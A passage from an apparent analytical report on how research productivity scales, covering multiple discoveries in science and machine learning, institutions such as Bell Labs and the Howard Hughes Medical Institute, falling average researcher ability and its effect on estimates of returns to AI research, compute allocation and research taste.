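All these counts depend on how loosely "the same discovery" is defined. If "electric light" counts as one invention, dozens of different lamps become a single multiple. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) cites the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's study of the discovery of energy conservation, a standard example of a multiple. Kuhn found that the supposed discoverers had said different things. Most had a piece of the theory, and later work put the pieces together.

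The modern test that Li and colleagues use is also loose. They count two papers as the same discovery if both displace the same earlier paper, meaning that later authors cite the new work instead of the old. When they checked the most disruptive two percent of papers, only 62 percent were even in the same broad field, such as molecular biology, as the paper they displaced. Two papers that displace the same work can therefore be about different things.

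Multiple discoveries must also be independent of each other. Li and colleagues present the structure of DNA as a multiple discovery because Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling also proposed a double helix in 1953. But James Watson and Francis Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray results before they built their model.

### How often rivals finish together

Lists of famous cases are also biased, because the people who compile them look for multiples and know the history of great discoveries best. Such lists show only that multiples are possible, as New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* points out. Finding out how common they are requires something closer to a census.

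*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies races between teams of structural biologists to work out the three-dimensional shape of the same protein. Scientists in this field deposit each finished structure in a shared database, where it stays confidential until publication, usually two to six months later. If two teams deposit the same structure before either result is public, neither can have copied the other. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 5 percent of all projects.

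The biologists overestimated the chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication, putting it at 27 percent when it was actually 3 percent. Scientists' worries about priority are therefore poor evidence for Merton's view that every discovery has rivals.

A 3 percent chance over about four months corresponds to a k of 0.09 a year and an expected delay of 11 years. An older survey implies a much longer delay. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics about their current project, and 1.2 percent said someone had already anticipated it. New Things Under the Sun assumes they were on average halfway through, so the risk over a whole project is about 2.5 percent. If a project takes a year, the expected delay is 40 years. The chance that nobody makes the discovery within 20 years is about 16 percent on the first estimate and 61 percent on the second.

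Both figures are uncertain. The first extrapolates from a few months of data to decades, and the second depends on how long a project takes and leaves out people who dropped a project after a rival published. Other records don't settle the question. Michaël Bikard found 10,927 pairs of biomedical papers that later authors habitually cite together in the same brackets, often a sign that both papers reported the same discovery. But his method works only for papers with enough citations, so it doesn't give a rate. The American patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first between 1998 and 2014, only about one for every 5,000 successful applications.

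If multiples are this rare, duplicated discoveries can't explain a parallelisation exponent λ far below 1. In Simonton's model, doubling the number of researchers doubles μ. If μ starts at 1, this increases the number of discoveries made at least once by 37 percent, so λ is about 0.45. But if only 3 percent of the discoveries made are multiples, μ is about 0.06. Doubling the number of researchers then produces 94 percent more discoveries, and λ is about 0.96. This calculation leaves out the effort of people who give up early because a rival is ahead, and it counts every discovery equally.

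More teams compete to make important discoveries. New Things Under the Sun describes work by Hill and Stein, who used what was known beforehand to predict how many citations each protein structure would receive. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted more teams, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the chance that some rival succeeds is 10 percent a year, the chance that nobody succeeds in 20 years is only 12 percent. New Things Under the Sun concludes that the discoveries most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

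Machine learning may have many of these. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) examined 36,113 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and found almost no correlation between reviewers' scores and how much a paper went on to redirect research. The measure of redirection is imperfect, since it placed a well-known paper on diffusion models, which now generate most AI images, in the bottom third. Still, if reviewers can't recognise such papers when they read them, probably few rivals were looking for the same ideas.

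Periods of isolation test more directly whether people repeat each other's discoveries. During the First World War, scientific journals reached enemy countries more than a year late. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found that the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike every year, though this shows only that scientists' topics diverged. The Cold War also isolated researchers. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when the Soviet Union opened up and he learned that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems.

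### Three cases from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers often post papers online before peer review, which, as Huang notes, lets ideas spread within months. This also shortens the period in which a rival can make the same discovery without knowing about the first. If this blind period lasts w years, the chance of a multiple is 1 − e^(−kw). At k = 0.5, the chance is 22 percent for a blind period of six months but only 4 percent for one month, although the expected delay without the first team is two years in both cases. Multiples can therefore be rare even when the delay would have been short.

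The variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to generate new data, such as images. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling at the University of Amsterdam posted their paper describing it on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind posted theirs on 16 January 2014. Both teams had found the same way to train a network that contains random sampling, and Kingma and Welling later wrote that the other team had worked independently. If either team had not existed, the field would still have had the core method at most a month later.

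Several researchers developed versions of backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each connection in a neural network, between 1970 and 1986. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying way of computing derivatives in 1970, without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos described a similar method in his 1974 doctoral thesis and published its use in neural networks in 1982. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published versions in 1985, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known paper in 1986.

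The later groups worked independently, largely without knowing about the earlier ones. Whether they all made the same discovery depends on what counts as the discovery. Linnainmaa had the calculation 16 years before the famous 1986 paper, but that paper has a much stronger claim to having shown that networks trained this way learn useful internal features. Merton thought such repetition was useful because a discovery can go unnoticed, and making it again gives it another chance to be noticed. Without Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, the algorithm would hardly have been delayed, but its adoption might have come years later.

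Reasoning models are the least independent of the three. These language models learn to work through a problem at length before answering. They are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and receives rewards for success. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. It kept most of the method secret but reported that results continued to improve with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model on 20 November and released the full model, R1, with a paper on the method, on 20 January 2025. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, presented its own, Kimi k1.5, the same day.

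A rival benefits from knowing that an approach works. Suppose a laboratory has ten equally promising approaches, each takes two months to test, and only one works. If it tests them one at a time, it will find the right one after 11 months on average. If a competitor reveals which approach works, the laboratory needs only two. DeepSeek had already used reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics in February 2024, so it might have made the discovery alone. But OpenAI's announcement gave it a reason to put more people and chips into this approach.

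R1 came out four months after o1, but its developers had a hint from OpenAI's announcement of o1. Without OpenAI, the delay could have been much longer. It would probably have been at least two months, since the first rival models took that long even with the hint. R1 and Kimi k1.5 look more independent of each other than of o1, but both teams had seen the announcement.

### The transformer as a possible singleton

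The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, is a good candidate for a singleton. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need*, posted on 12 June 2017. Earlier language models mostly read text one word at a time. The transformer relies on attention, which lets the model relate each word directly to every other, so chips can process the whole text in parallel during training.

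No other team is known to have had an equivalent design at the time. Attention had been public since 2014, and many strong groups were working on machine translation, but for almost three years nobody built a competitive translation system from attention alone. A team at Facebook had nearly the same goal, to avoid reading word by word, and most of the same parts, but it chose a different design. In May 2017 it published a fast translation system based on convolutions, which combine neighbouring words, with attention added.

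But the Facebook paper also shows that rivals were close. They had the same chips, which are well suited to parallel processing, and smaller models had already used attention without reading word by word. The lack of a second transformer is weak evidence because nobody could discover it independently once the transformer paper was public. Even if rivals would have taken two years on average to find it, there was a 78 percent chance that none would do so during six months in which they didn't know about it.

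A delay of one to a few years therefore seems more likely than a delay of a few weeks or a permanent one, though this is only a judgement. Rivals might also have improved the convolutional design until it worked as well as the transformer, perhaps making the transformer unnecessary. For software efficiency, the relevant delay is the time until the field would have had something equally good, which could have been much shorter than the wait for the same architecture.

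## Institutions that turned talent into breakthroughs

The transformer came from Google, which had hired many able researchers and equipped them well. As with every famous laboratory, it is unclear whether Google made these people more productive or only hired people who would have done equally well elsewhere.

Economists call the first possibility a treatment effect and the second selection:

laboratory's lead over others = treatment effect + selection

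If 100 researchers at a famous laboratory make six important discoveries a year and 100 researchers elsewhere make two, the famous laboratory leads by four. If its researchers would have made five at an ordinary laboratory, three of the four extra discoveries come from selection (whom the laboratory hires) and one from treatment (the effect of working there).

An institution that only selects talented researchers changes where discoveries happen, not how many there are. It adds to the total when it raises researchers' quality, q, through training, or gives people of the same q more equipment, more time, better problems or more useful colleagues. A field whose institutions improve in these ways can therefore make faster progress with the same number of researchers.

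### Bell Labs, Cambridge and Google

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on American telephone service. In the late 1960s it employed about 15,000 people, including about 1,200 with doctorates. Its staff invented the transistor in 1947, and work there has won about ten Nobel Prizes.

The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, which the British government funds, began in 1947 with two people, Max Perutz and John Kendrew, and now has several hundred staff. Watson and Crick worked there when they found the structure of DNA. The laboratory's scientists have shared 12 Nobel Prizes, though Fred Sanger won one of these before he joined.

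The transformer team had only eight members, in a company with tens of thousands of employees.

A Japanese laboratory with good staff and plenty of money achieved much less. The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology opened in 1982 to develop computers that could reason, and had about a hundred researchers at its height. The government spent more than $400 million on the project over ten years. The researchers built working parallel computers, but ordinary machines were improving quickly, and few people outside the project adopted its computers or the logic-based programming behind them.

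| | Bell Labs | Cambridge laboratory | Transformer team | Japanese institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Staff scientists recruited at leading universities | A few senior scientists picked people they thought promising | Google employees and an intern joined out of interest | Computer companies lent young researchers for a few years |
| Money and equipment | Telephone revenue paid for workshops and technicians | Long-term government funding paid for shared equipment | One machine with eight chips trained the final models | Government money paid for custom-built computers |
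| Choice of problems | Managers chose broad areas, and researchers chose the approach | Small groups chose their own | Researchers proposed the project | A national plan fixed the approach in advance |
| Contact | Physicists, chemists and engineers worked in the same groups | Groups shared instruments and a canteen | People from several Google teams worked together | Researchers from rival companies worked side by side |

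All four had able people, secure funding and close contact between specialists. They differed most in who chose the problems and how easily researchers could change course. At Bell Labs, William Shockley's first design for a semiconductor amplifier failed. John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface had caused the failure, so the group stopped trying to build the device and studied surfaces instead, which led to the transistor. The Japanese researchers had much less room to abandon logic programming, because it was the point of the project.

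Four cases can't show that this difference was decisive, especially since the first three are famous because they succeeded. Bell Labs also had expensive failures, such as the Picturephone, a video telephone that AT&T launched in 1970 and hardly anyone bought.

Expensive equipment doesn't seem to have been essential either. The largest model in the transformer paper trained in three and a half days on a single machine, which many universities could have afforded. Testing the earlier variants probably took much more computing power, and Google's researchers could do so without applying for a grant.

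### Time to fail

Perutz began studying the blood protein haemoglobin in 1937 and did not determine its structure until 1959. Few scientists can count on funding for that long. The usual grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project. NIH reviewers often want evidence that the project will work.

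In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into the third anyway, knowing that failure would end his funding. That work won him a Nobel Prize in 2007.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, supports people instead of projects. It usually appoints scientists for five years and typically renews the appointment at least once. Those who lose their place get two more years of money while they look for other funds. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested whether these terms lead to better research. It compared how output changed among 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 and among 393 winners of early-career prizes, who relied mainly on NIH grants. The analysis left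 out 49 people who had no good counterpart in the other group and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the appointees.

The appointees published 39 percent more papers than they would have under ordinary funding, and 97 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. Each paper was therefore about 42 percent more likely to reach the top 1 percent (1.97 / 1.39 = 1.42). The gains in quality and quantity took four to five years to appear, which is longer than many grants last.

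Azoulay and colleagues also found that appointees published 35 percent more "flops", meaning papers less cited than any they had published before their appointment. They see this as a sign that the appointees took more risks. But the appointees published 39 percent more papers overall, so they should have had about 39 percent more flops even without taking extra risks. The two percentages come from different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that a typical paper became more likely to fail. The change in topics is better evidence of risk-taking, because the appointees moved further from their earlier subjects than the prize winners did and worked on newer ones.

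Some of the effect could still come from selection. The institute's judges may have recognised people who were about to try something new, and no statistical adjustment can remove a difference that only the judges saw. The institute's research budgets were also generous, and its appointees published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH funding. The study therefore supports the combination of more money, more time and freedom to change course, but it does not show how much each part contributed.

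### Training

MIT's admissions rankings predict research success well, and they also help show what a doctoral programme adds. Angrist and colleagues compared economists whom MIT had ranked about equally as applicants but who earned their doctorates at different universities. They also controlled for where each person had applied, since ambitious people tend to apply to leading programmes.

Controlling for the rankings removed much of the gap between elite and other graduates, so a good part of it was selection. But graduates of the eight leading programmes still published 60 to 75 percent more than comparable graduates of other American universities. This measure of publication gives more weight to articles in influential journals and, as Angrist and colleagues explain, divides the credit for each article among its authors. Differences among the eight programmes were fairly small.

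Some selection may remain, because other universities' committees could have noticed strengths or weaknesses that MIT's did not. The estimate also includes all the later effects of an elite degree. If a well-known university's name gets someone a first job with less teaching and more research money, her output will rise even if she learned nothing extra as a student. That increase would still be a treatment effect, but it would come from resources rather than a higher q. Angrist and colleagues find little sign that fellow students or connections with journal editors explain the advantage.

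In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs find only limited evidence that good advisers make their students more successful. Advisers whose students do well seem to attract students who would have done well anyway. The evidence for an effect is strongest for advisers who publish a lot, which fits Waldinger's finding that German doctoral students did worse when their departments lost eminent professors.

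Angrist and Diederichs also find that students' total research output rises in proportion to enrolment, with no sign that larger classes do harm. If leading programmes really add 60 percent or more, and could still do so with more students, expanding them would raise the quality of the whole profession.

### Clusters of inventors

Bell Labs brought many specialists together in one building, and regions such as Silicon Valley do something similar on a larger scale. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) reports that the ten largest clusters in computer science contain 69 percent of American inventors in that field. Moretti followed about 110,000 inventors and concluded that they produce more and better patents after moving to a larger cluster.

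Moretti's main estimate is an elasticity of 0.0676, meaning that a 10 percent larger cluster raises each inventor's patent output by about 0.7 percent. Doubling the cluster raises output per inventor by 4.8 percent (2^0.0676 ≈ 1.048). The effect on each inventor is small, but Moretti calculated that spreading the inventors in each field evenly across cities would reduce the number of American patents by 11 percent.

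These figures hold only if cluster size causes the extra patents, and the evidence for that has weakened. In a comment in the July issue of the *American Economic Review*, Wiebe (2026) found serious errors in two of Moretti's tests.

The first test was meant to rule out selection, since promising inventors may choose to move to large clusters. It followed inventors who moved between cities but did not use the resulting change in cluster size. When Wiebe rebuilt the test to compare moves to larger and smaller clusters, he found no effect.

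The second test was meant to rule out local causes, such as a subsidy that attracts inventors and also helps them patent more. Moretti used changes in the number of inventors in other cities to predict the growth of each cluster. But his program had not sorted the data by city, so it calculated differences between cities instead of changes over time within a city. With the error corrected, the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

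Clusters may still make inventors more productive despite Wiebe's results, because the patent data misclassify some moves and such errors could hide a real effect. Inventors in large clusters do patent more, but Moretti's estimates no longer show how much of that is due to the cluster. The stronger evidence for spillovers comes from the deaths of leading scientists, where distance made no difference.

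### Hidden stars and lost inventors

An institution can only help talented people if it finds them. Until the 1960s, universities had no practical way to count how often other scientists cited a candidate's work. The first Science Citation Index, published in 1963, listed every citation made in 613 journals during 1961. It did not cover 1962 or 1963, and it left out many journals. *Measuring Science* (Hager, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2024) used these gaps to study what happens when employers get better information. Hiring committees could see a citation made in *Nature* in 1961 but not one made there in 1962, although modern databases include both.

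By 1969, scientists whose visible citation count was 10 percentiles higher worked in departments ranked 2.5 percentiles higher, compared with only 0.6 percentiles for the same difference in invisible citations. Visible citations helped scientists move to better departments that were far away or had never cited their work, but made no difference for nearby departments, which presumably already knew about them. Hager and colleagues found that "hidden stars", highly cited scientists in low-ranked departments, benefited most. Hidden stars typically had doctorates from weaker universities and were more likely than other stars to be women.

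Better matching increases total output only if good departments help able people more than they help other people. Imagine two scientists who would publish ten and five papers in an ordinary department. If a leading department raises anyone's output by 60 percent, the two publish 16 + 5 = 21 papers when it hires the better scientist and 10 + 8 = 18 when it hires the other. But if it adds three papers to anyone's output, the total is 18 either way. Hager and colleagues measured where people worked but not how much scientific output rose as a result, so they do not show which case is closer to the truth.

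The index also further helped scientists who already had an advantage. A scientist 10 percentiles higher in citations visible in the index was 19 percent more likely to win a National Science Foundation grant, but equally influential work that the index had missed did not bring the same boost.

Many talented people never get far enough for a research department to consider them. *Who becomes an inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked patents to tax and school records. Children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Differences in mathematics scores at about age eight accounted for less than a third of the gap between rich and poor. Growing up among inventors made children more likely to become inventors themselves, often in the same technology.

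If women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from well-off families, the United States would have about four times as many inventors. No policy is likely to close the whole gap, and most patents are minor. Still, many more people could evidently do good research than do now.

### Who gets the chips

AI laboratories face the same matching problem with computing power. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg promised that Meta's new AI laboratory would have by far the most compute per researcher in the industry, and said the people he was recruiting wanted few people reporting to them and a lot of chips. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, and its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told staff a smaller team would give each person more influence.

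At OpenAI, a few leaders decide how to divide the compute. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, described the process in 2025 as "pain and suffering". Mark Chen, the chief research officer, has said he and the chief scientist regularly rank the company's research projects and allocate compute accordingly.

This evidence is thin. Executives describe a policy, sometimes while recruiting, but don't say how many chips individual researchers get or whether results improved when their allocations changed.

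A calculation can at least show how much this might matter. In the earlier example, 100 researchers had chips for 1,000 experiments a year. Suppose ten of them are exceptional and get three useful results from every ten experiments instead of one.

| Allocation of experiments | Useful results a year |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 120 |
| Half for ten people picked at random | 120 on average |
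| Half for ten people, five of them exceptional | 156 |
| Half for the ten exceptional people | 200 |

Giving half the chips to the right ten people raises output by two thirds without hiring anyone. If managers identify only five of them, the gain falls to 30 percent, and a manager who rewards whoever had the latest breakthrough may well gain no more than that.

The calculation also assumes that exceptional researchers have enough good ideas for five times as many experiments. If their extra experiments succeed only one time in ten, concentrating the chips gains nothing.

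Frequent ranking also does harm if the best projects are slow to show results. The scientists with Howard Hughes funding needed four to five years to pull ahead, and a manager who compared them with their peers after two would have seen no reason to keep funding them. The delay is probably shorter in AI than in biology, because AI experiments often take days or weeks. But a researcher who expects to lose her chips at the next review has the same reason to choose a safe project as a biologist with a three-year grant.

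## How a growing workforce can lower average ability and distort estimates of returns

Institutions can raise what a given researcher achieves, but average achievement also depends on who becomes a researcher. If the most able people enter a field first, the average falls as the field grows. Economists call this a composition effect, because the average changes even though no individual gets better or worse.

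If a field has 100 researchers of quality 1 and recruits 100 more of quality 0.7, headcount doubles, but effective research input rises only from 100 to 170 units, and average quality falls by 15 percent. An economist who measures research input by headcount will overstate its growth and so understate how much progress each unit of input brings.

The effect disappears if people choose research for reasons unrelated to their ability. This may have been nearly true of American physics in the 1960s. Cole and Meyer found that physicists hired during that decade's boom were about as likely as those hired earlier to produce work that others cited.

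### The bias in the returns parameter

When research input and software efficiency both grow steadily, the returns parameter r is the growth of S divided by the growth of input. An estimate based on headcount, N, leaves out the change in average quality, q̄. The corrected value is:

r = r_headcount · Δln N / (Δln N + Δln q̄)

Here Δln means the change in the natural logarithm. In the example, ln N rises by 0.69 and ln q̄ falls by 0.16, so the log of total ability rises by 0.53. If software efficiency doubled over the same period, r is 0.69/0.69, or 1, when input is measured by headcount, and 0.69/0.53, or about 1.3, when it is measured by total ability.

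Since r = 1 is the threshold for AI-driven progress to speed up, even a modest fall in average ability can change the forecast. An estimate of r that corrects for this fall is also more relevant to a workforce of AI copies, because all copies of a model are equally able.

| Change in average quality while headcount doubles | Corrected r, if headcount gives 1 |
|---|---|
| Falls by 30% | 2.1 |
| Falls by 15% | 1.3 |
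| No change | 1.0 |
| Rises by 15% | 0.8 |
| Rises by 30% | 0.7 |

The bias is smaller when headcount grows a lot. If average quality fell by the same 15 percent while headcount and software efficiency both rose eightfold, the corrected r would be only 1.08.

The formula puts quality inside the parallelisation exponent λ. If quality belongs outside the exponent, the correction becomes Δln q̄ / λ and the bias is larger. With λ = 0.5, a 15 percent fall in quality has the same effect as losing 28 percent of the staff, and the corrected r in the example is 1.9.

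### How far ability fell in American research

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimated the composition effect for the United States between 1960 and 2017. They defined researchers as graduates in scientific, engineering and related jobs whose main activity was research or development. The number of researchers rose about sixfold, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. Research grew because many more people went to college. The share of workers with a degree rose from 10 to 37 percent, while the share of graduates working as researchers fell from 5.6 to 3.7 percent.

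In Ekerdt and Wu's model, each person has a general ability useful in any graduate job, one specific to research and one specific to other graduate work. People go to college if they expect to benefit, and graduates then choose between research and other work. Nobody can observe these abilities directly, but the model assumes that they determine earnings, so the pattern of earnings provides information about them.

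Part of that information comes from people who switch into or out of research. Someone who leaves research was probably already close to choosing another job, so her pay indicates how able a marginal researcher is. In a survey that followed the same graduates between 2010 and 2015, researchers who were about to leave earned about 8 percent less than those who stayed, so the marginal researcher seems less able than the average one. Graduates who were about to move into research earned about 20 percent more than those who stayed in other work.

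The rest comes from the spread of earnings. If expanding colleges admit less able people, graduates' earnings should become more unequal, and they did. The more inequality rises as colleges expand, the larger the model's estimate of the fall in ability.

Ekerdt and Wu concluded that researchers' average ability had fallen by 49 percent. Almost all of the decline came from the growth of college education. Graduates' choices between research and other work slightly raised the average, because a shrinking share of graduates went into research and those who did tended to be more able.

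The estimate has changed little since then. The American Economic Review has accepted the paper. In the July 2026 supplement, Ekerdt and Wu estimate a decline of 52.6 percent between 1960 and 2021. The sampling error is only a few percentage points either way, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

### A temporary drag on growth

The composition effect differs from duplicated work in that it lowers average ability only if research takes a larger share of the population, whereas duplication grows with the number of researchers. If a country's population and its research workforce both doubled, researchers would duplicate more of each other's work, but their average ability would stay the same.

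The share of people doing research can't rise forever, so the composition effect eventually stops. In the standard growth model, research input then grows only as fast as the population, and productivity grows at r times that rate.

In slides from January 2025, Ekerdt and Wu give an example in which productivity grows by 1.5 percent a year and the population by 1 percent. The number of researchers has grown 1.72 times as fast as productivity, so r is 1/1.72, or 0.58, and long-run growth is 0.58 percent a year. Adjusted for ability, research input has grown only 0.93 times as fast as productivity. This raises r to 1.08 and long-run growth to 1.08 percent a year, about 1.85 times the unadjusted rate.

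That multiple comes from the earlier estimate of the decline in ability. The abstract of the revised *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* mentions only "substantial upward revisions" to predicted growth. We also can't infer r for software from an r of 1.08 for the whole American economy, because the ideas and the workforce are different.

### How much to trust the estimate

The result depends mainly on the assumption that selection caused the entire increase in earnings inequality among graduates. If new technology raised the pay of the best graduates for other reasons, ability fell by less than the model implies. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge this, but note that other influences could also have reduced inequality, in which case ability fell by more. They checked their model against earlier work by Carneiro and Lee, who found that the extra pay graduates earn would have been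 about 30 percent higher if graduates' average ability had not declined between 1960 and 2000, compared with 32 percent in the model.

The estimated decline depends moderately on assumptions about immigrants' ability. For the period since 1970, Ekerdt and Wu estimate a decline of 37.6 percent if immigrants and people born in the United States are equally able on average. If they attribute all differences in pay and career between the two groups to ability, the estimate is 31.7 percent. They consider this assumption extreme because it would make the average immigrant more able than about 95 percent of American-born workers.

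The model also holds the abilities of the whole population fixed, so it captures only the effect of who enters research. Better schools or doctoral training could have raised everyone's quality at the same time. If selection halved average quality and better training raised it by 30 percent, the bias formula should use the net decline of 35 percent.

A Danish study measured ability by IQ rather than pay. Ekerdt and Wu report that in this study, Akcigit, Pearce and Prato examined a 2002 policy that increased the number of doctoral students and found that the average IQ of new students dropped substantially. This supports the claim that average ability falls as the workforce grows, but IQ is a poor measure of how much someone will discover, so the study can't confirm that ability halved in the United States.

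### Why dividing by wages doesn't solve the problem

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* appears to account for ability because it measures effective researchers instead of the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree. If better researchers earn more, this seems to count each of them as more than one person.

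Suppose that one unit of ability costs $100,000 a year. The original 100 researchers, all of quality 1, cost $10 million a year. After the expansion, 200 researchers with an average quality of 0.85 cost $17 million, or $85,000 each on average. Dividing $17 million by the price of a unit of ability gives the correct effective input, 170, while dividing it by the average salary just gives the headcount, 200. But one can't work out the price of a unit of ability without already knowing the average researcher's ability.

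Dividing research spending by the average wage of all graduates corrects a little for differences in ability. If chip designers earn twice as much as the average graduate, each of them counts as two researchers. But if college expansion lowers the ability of all graduates, their average wage falls too, so the decline doesn't show up in the effective number of researchers. Nearly all of the decline that Ekerdt and Wu estimate comes from this general fall in graduates' ability. Their plain count of researchers has grown at a similar rate to Bloom and colleagues' effective number.

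Correcting the error would weaken the finding that ideas are getting harder to find, but not overturn it. Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold rise in the number of researchers needed to double chip density. If the ability of chip researchers fell by 38 percent, as it did for American researchers in general since 1970, the rise would still be about elevenfold. Their work on health doesn't use wages. According to the OECD, it measures research effort by the number of scientific papers or clinical trials, and still finds declining returns.

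### The burden of knowledge

Researchers can also become less productive without being less able. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Benjamin Jones argued that each generation has to learn more than the last before it can add anything new, so people start original work later or specialise more narrowly. If a 40-year career includes ten years of training instead of five, the time left for research falls by 14 percent, from 35 years to 30. An economist who sees only output per researcher could easily mistake this loss of research time for a fall in ability.

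Ekerdt and Wu compared patents from the first ten years of inventors' careers, adjusting for the year of each patent. Inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. The later inventors may have been less able, or they may have needed more experience to reach the same level, and the patent data don't clearly distinguish between these two explanations.

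Test scores are more informative, because most people take the tests before they have any research training. Ekerdt and Wu used two American surveys that began following young people in 1979 and 1997. Those who became scientists or engineers had lower and more varied scores in the later survey, while the scores of people in other jobs showed no such change. The burden of knowledge can't explain this, though it may well have reduced productivity too.

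The composition effect and the burden of knowledge affect estimates of r differently. The composition effect doesn't make the ablest researchers less productive, so it is an error in measuring research input. The burden of knowledge slows even the ablest researchers and grows as knowledge accumulates, so it is one reason ideas get harder to find. It therefore belongs in the difficulty exponent β, and correcting research input for it would overstate the returns to human research. AI systems that do research might avoid part of this burden, since a developer can train a model once and give every copy the same knowledge.

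Some of the apparent decline may instead come from how economists measure output. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. A good idea that no company adopts does not raise national productivity. This matters less for software efficiency, which researchers can measure by running the new method.

### Which way the bias runs in AI

Both headcount and pay have risen in AI. Rapid hiring could have lowered average ability, as in American research as a whole. After a workforce grows by 30 percent a year for three years, most of its members are people who joined during that time. If more able researchers stay in AI longer, as Yu and colleagues found in biomedicine, a field full of newcomers contains many weaker researchers who will later leave.

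High pay could instead raise average ability as the AI workforce grows. AI employs a small part of all the people who could do technical research, so it can attract the ablest physicists, mathematicians and programmers from other work. American research as a whole has no comparable pool to draw on. But companies may also pay more simply because they are competing for the same people, in which case higher pay is not evidence of higher ability.

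The table shows how much this matters if software efficiency and headcount both double, and pay per researcher doubles relative to other graduates' pay.

| Measure of research input | Growth in input | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Spending divided by the wages of all graduates | 4 times | 0.5 |
| Headcount | 2 times | 1.0 |
| Headcount, with average ability down 15% | 1.7 times | 1.3 |

Dividing spending by graduates' wages measures research input correctly only if researchers' ability doubled along with their pay. If their pay rose only because of competition, this method counts the extra cost as extra research, and the estimate of r is far too low.

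The direction of the bias probably depends on how broadly the field is defined. Average ability has more likely fallen among everyone who publishes on AI, because so many people have entered the field. It may have held steady or risen at the few leading laboratories, which can outbid almost any other employer. Epoch AI's median r for computer vision is 1.4, based on a count of researchers across the field. It would rise to about 1.8 if average ability fell by 15 percent with each doubling of headcount, and drop to about 1.2 if ability rose by 15 percent.

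Settling whether growth has lowered average ability would require measuring each year's recruits by their ability before they entered AI, using evidence such as Olympiad scores or doctoral admissions rankings. Researchers could also use career records to check whether people who moved into AI from other fields had been above average there, and how they compared with those already in AI. Laboratories could compare newcomers and established researchers on projects of similar difficulty with the same number of chips.

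A survey like that of Bertolotti and colleagues could ask AI researchers how much salary they would give up for more computing power. One survey would show how unequal the researchers are, but measuring a trend would require repeating it as the field grows. In a single survey, a difference between recent recruits and veterans could come from experience, or from weaker veterans having already left.

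## Research taste: choosing which experiments to run

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from their results. It is part of what makes one AI researcher better than another. Olympiad scores, admissions rankings and surveys about salary can show that a researcher is better, but not what she does better.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new optimiser would help to train a large language model. She knows the field, including which optimisers others have tried. Her engineering skill lets her get the code working, and her speed lets her do it this week instead of next month. She uses taste when she decides to test the optimiser first on two small models of different sizes, because an advantage that shrinks as models grow may be worthless at full scale. She uses taste again when she sees the advantage shrink and drops the idea.

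### Why scarce compute makes taste valuable

In the earlier example of a laboratory with chips for 1,000 experiments a year, neither an ordinary recruit nor faster coding would add anything, because the chips are already in full use. But if the laboratory chose its 1,000 experiments better, it would get more results from the same people and chips.

Because AI systems write code and propose ideas so quickly, researchers increasingly have more ideas than they can pursue. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that staff who work with these models now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company has capacity for.

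Anthropic also gives a reason why taste might matter less than it seems. Breakthroughs like the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a fair point about choosing major research directions, but a laboratory that advances in small steps still has to decide which steps justify the compute they use.

### How much better choices add

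We can model each candidate experiment as having a true value, which nobody knows in advance, and a judged value, which is the laboratory's guess. We measure both in standard deviations from their averages and assume that both follow bell curves. The correlation between them, ρ, is 0 if the laboratory guesses blindly and 1 if its judgement is perfect.

A candidate that the laboratory judges to be one standard deviation above average will, on average, really be ρ standard deviations above. If the laboratory runs only the candidates it judges best, the average true value of its experiments therefore exceeds that of all candidates by:

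gain = ρ · i

Here i is the selection intensity, the average judged value of the chosen candidates. It depends only on the fraction chosen and equals the height of the bell curve at the cut-off divided by that fraction. It is 0.80 for the top half of candidates, 1.75 for the top tenth and 2.67 for the top hundredth.

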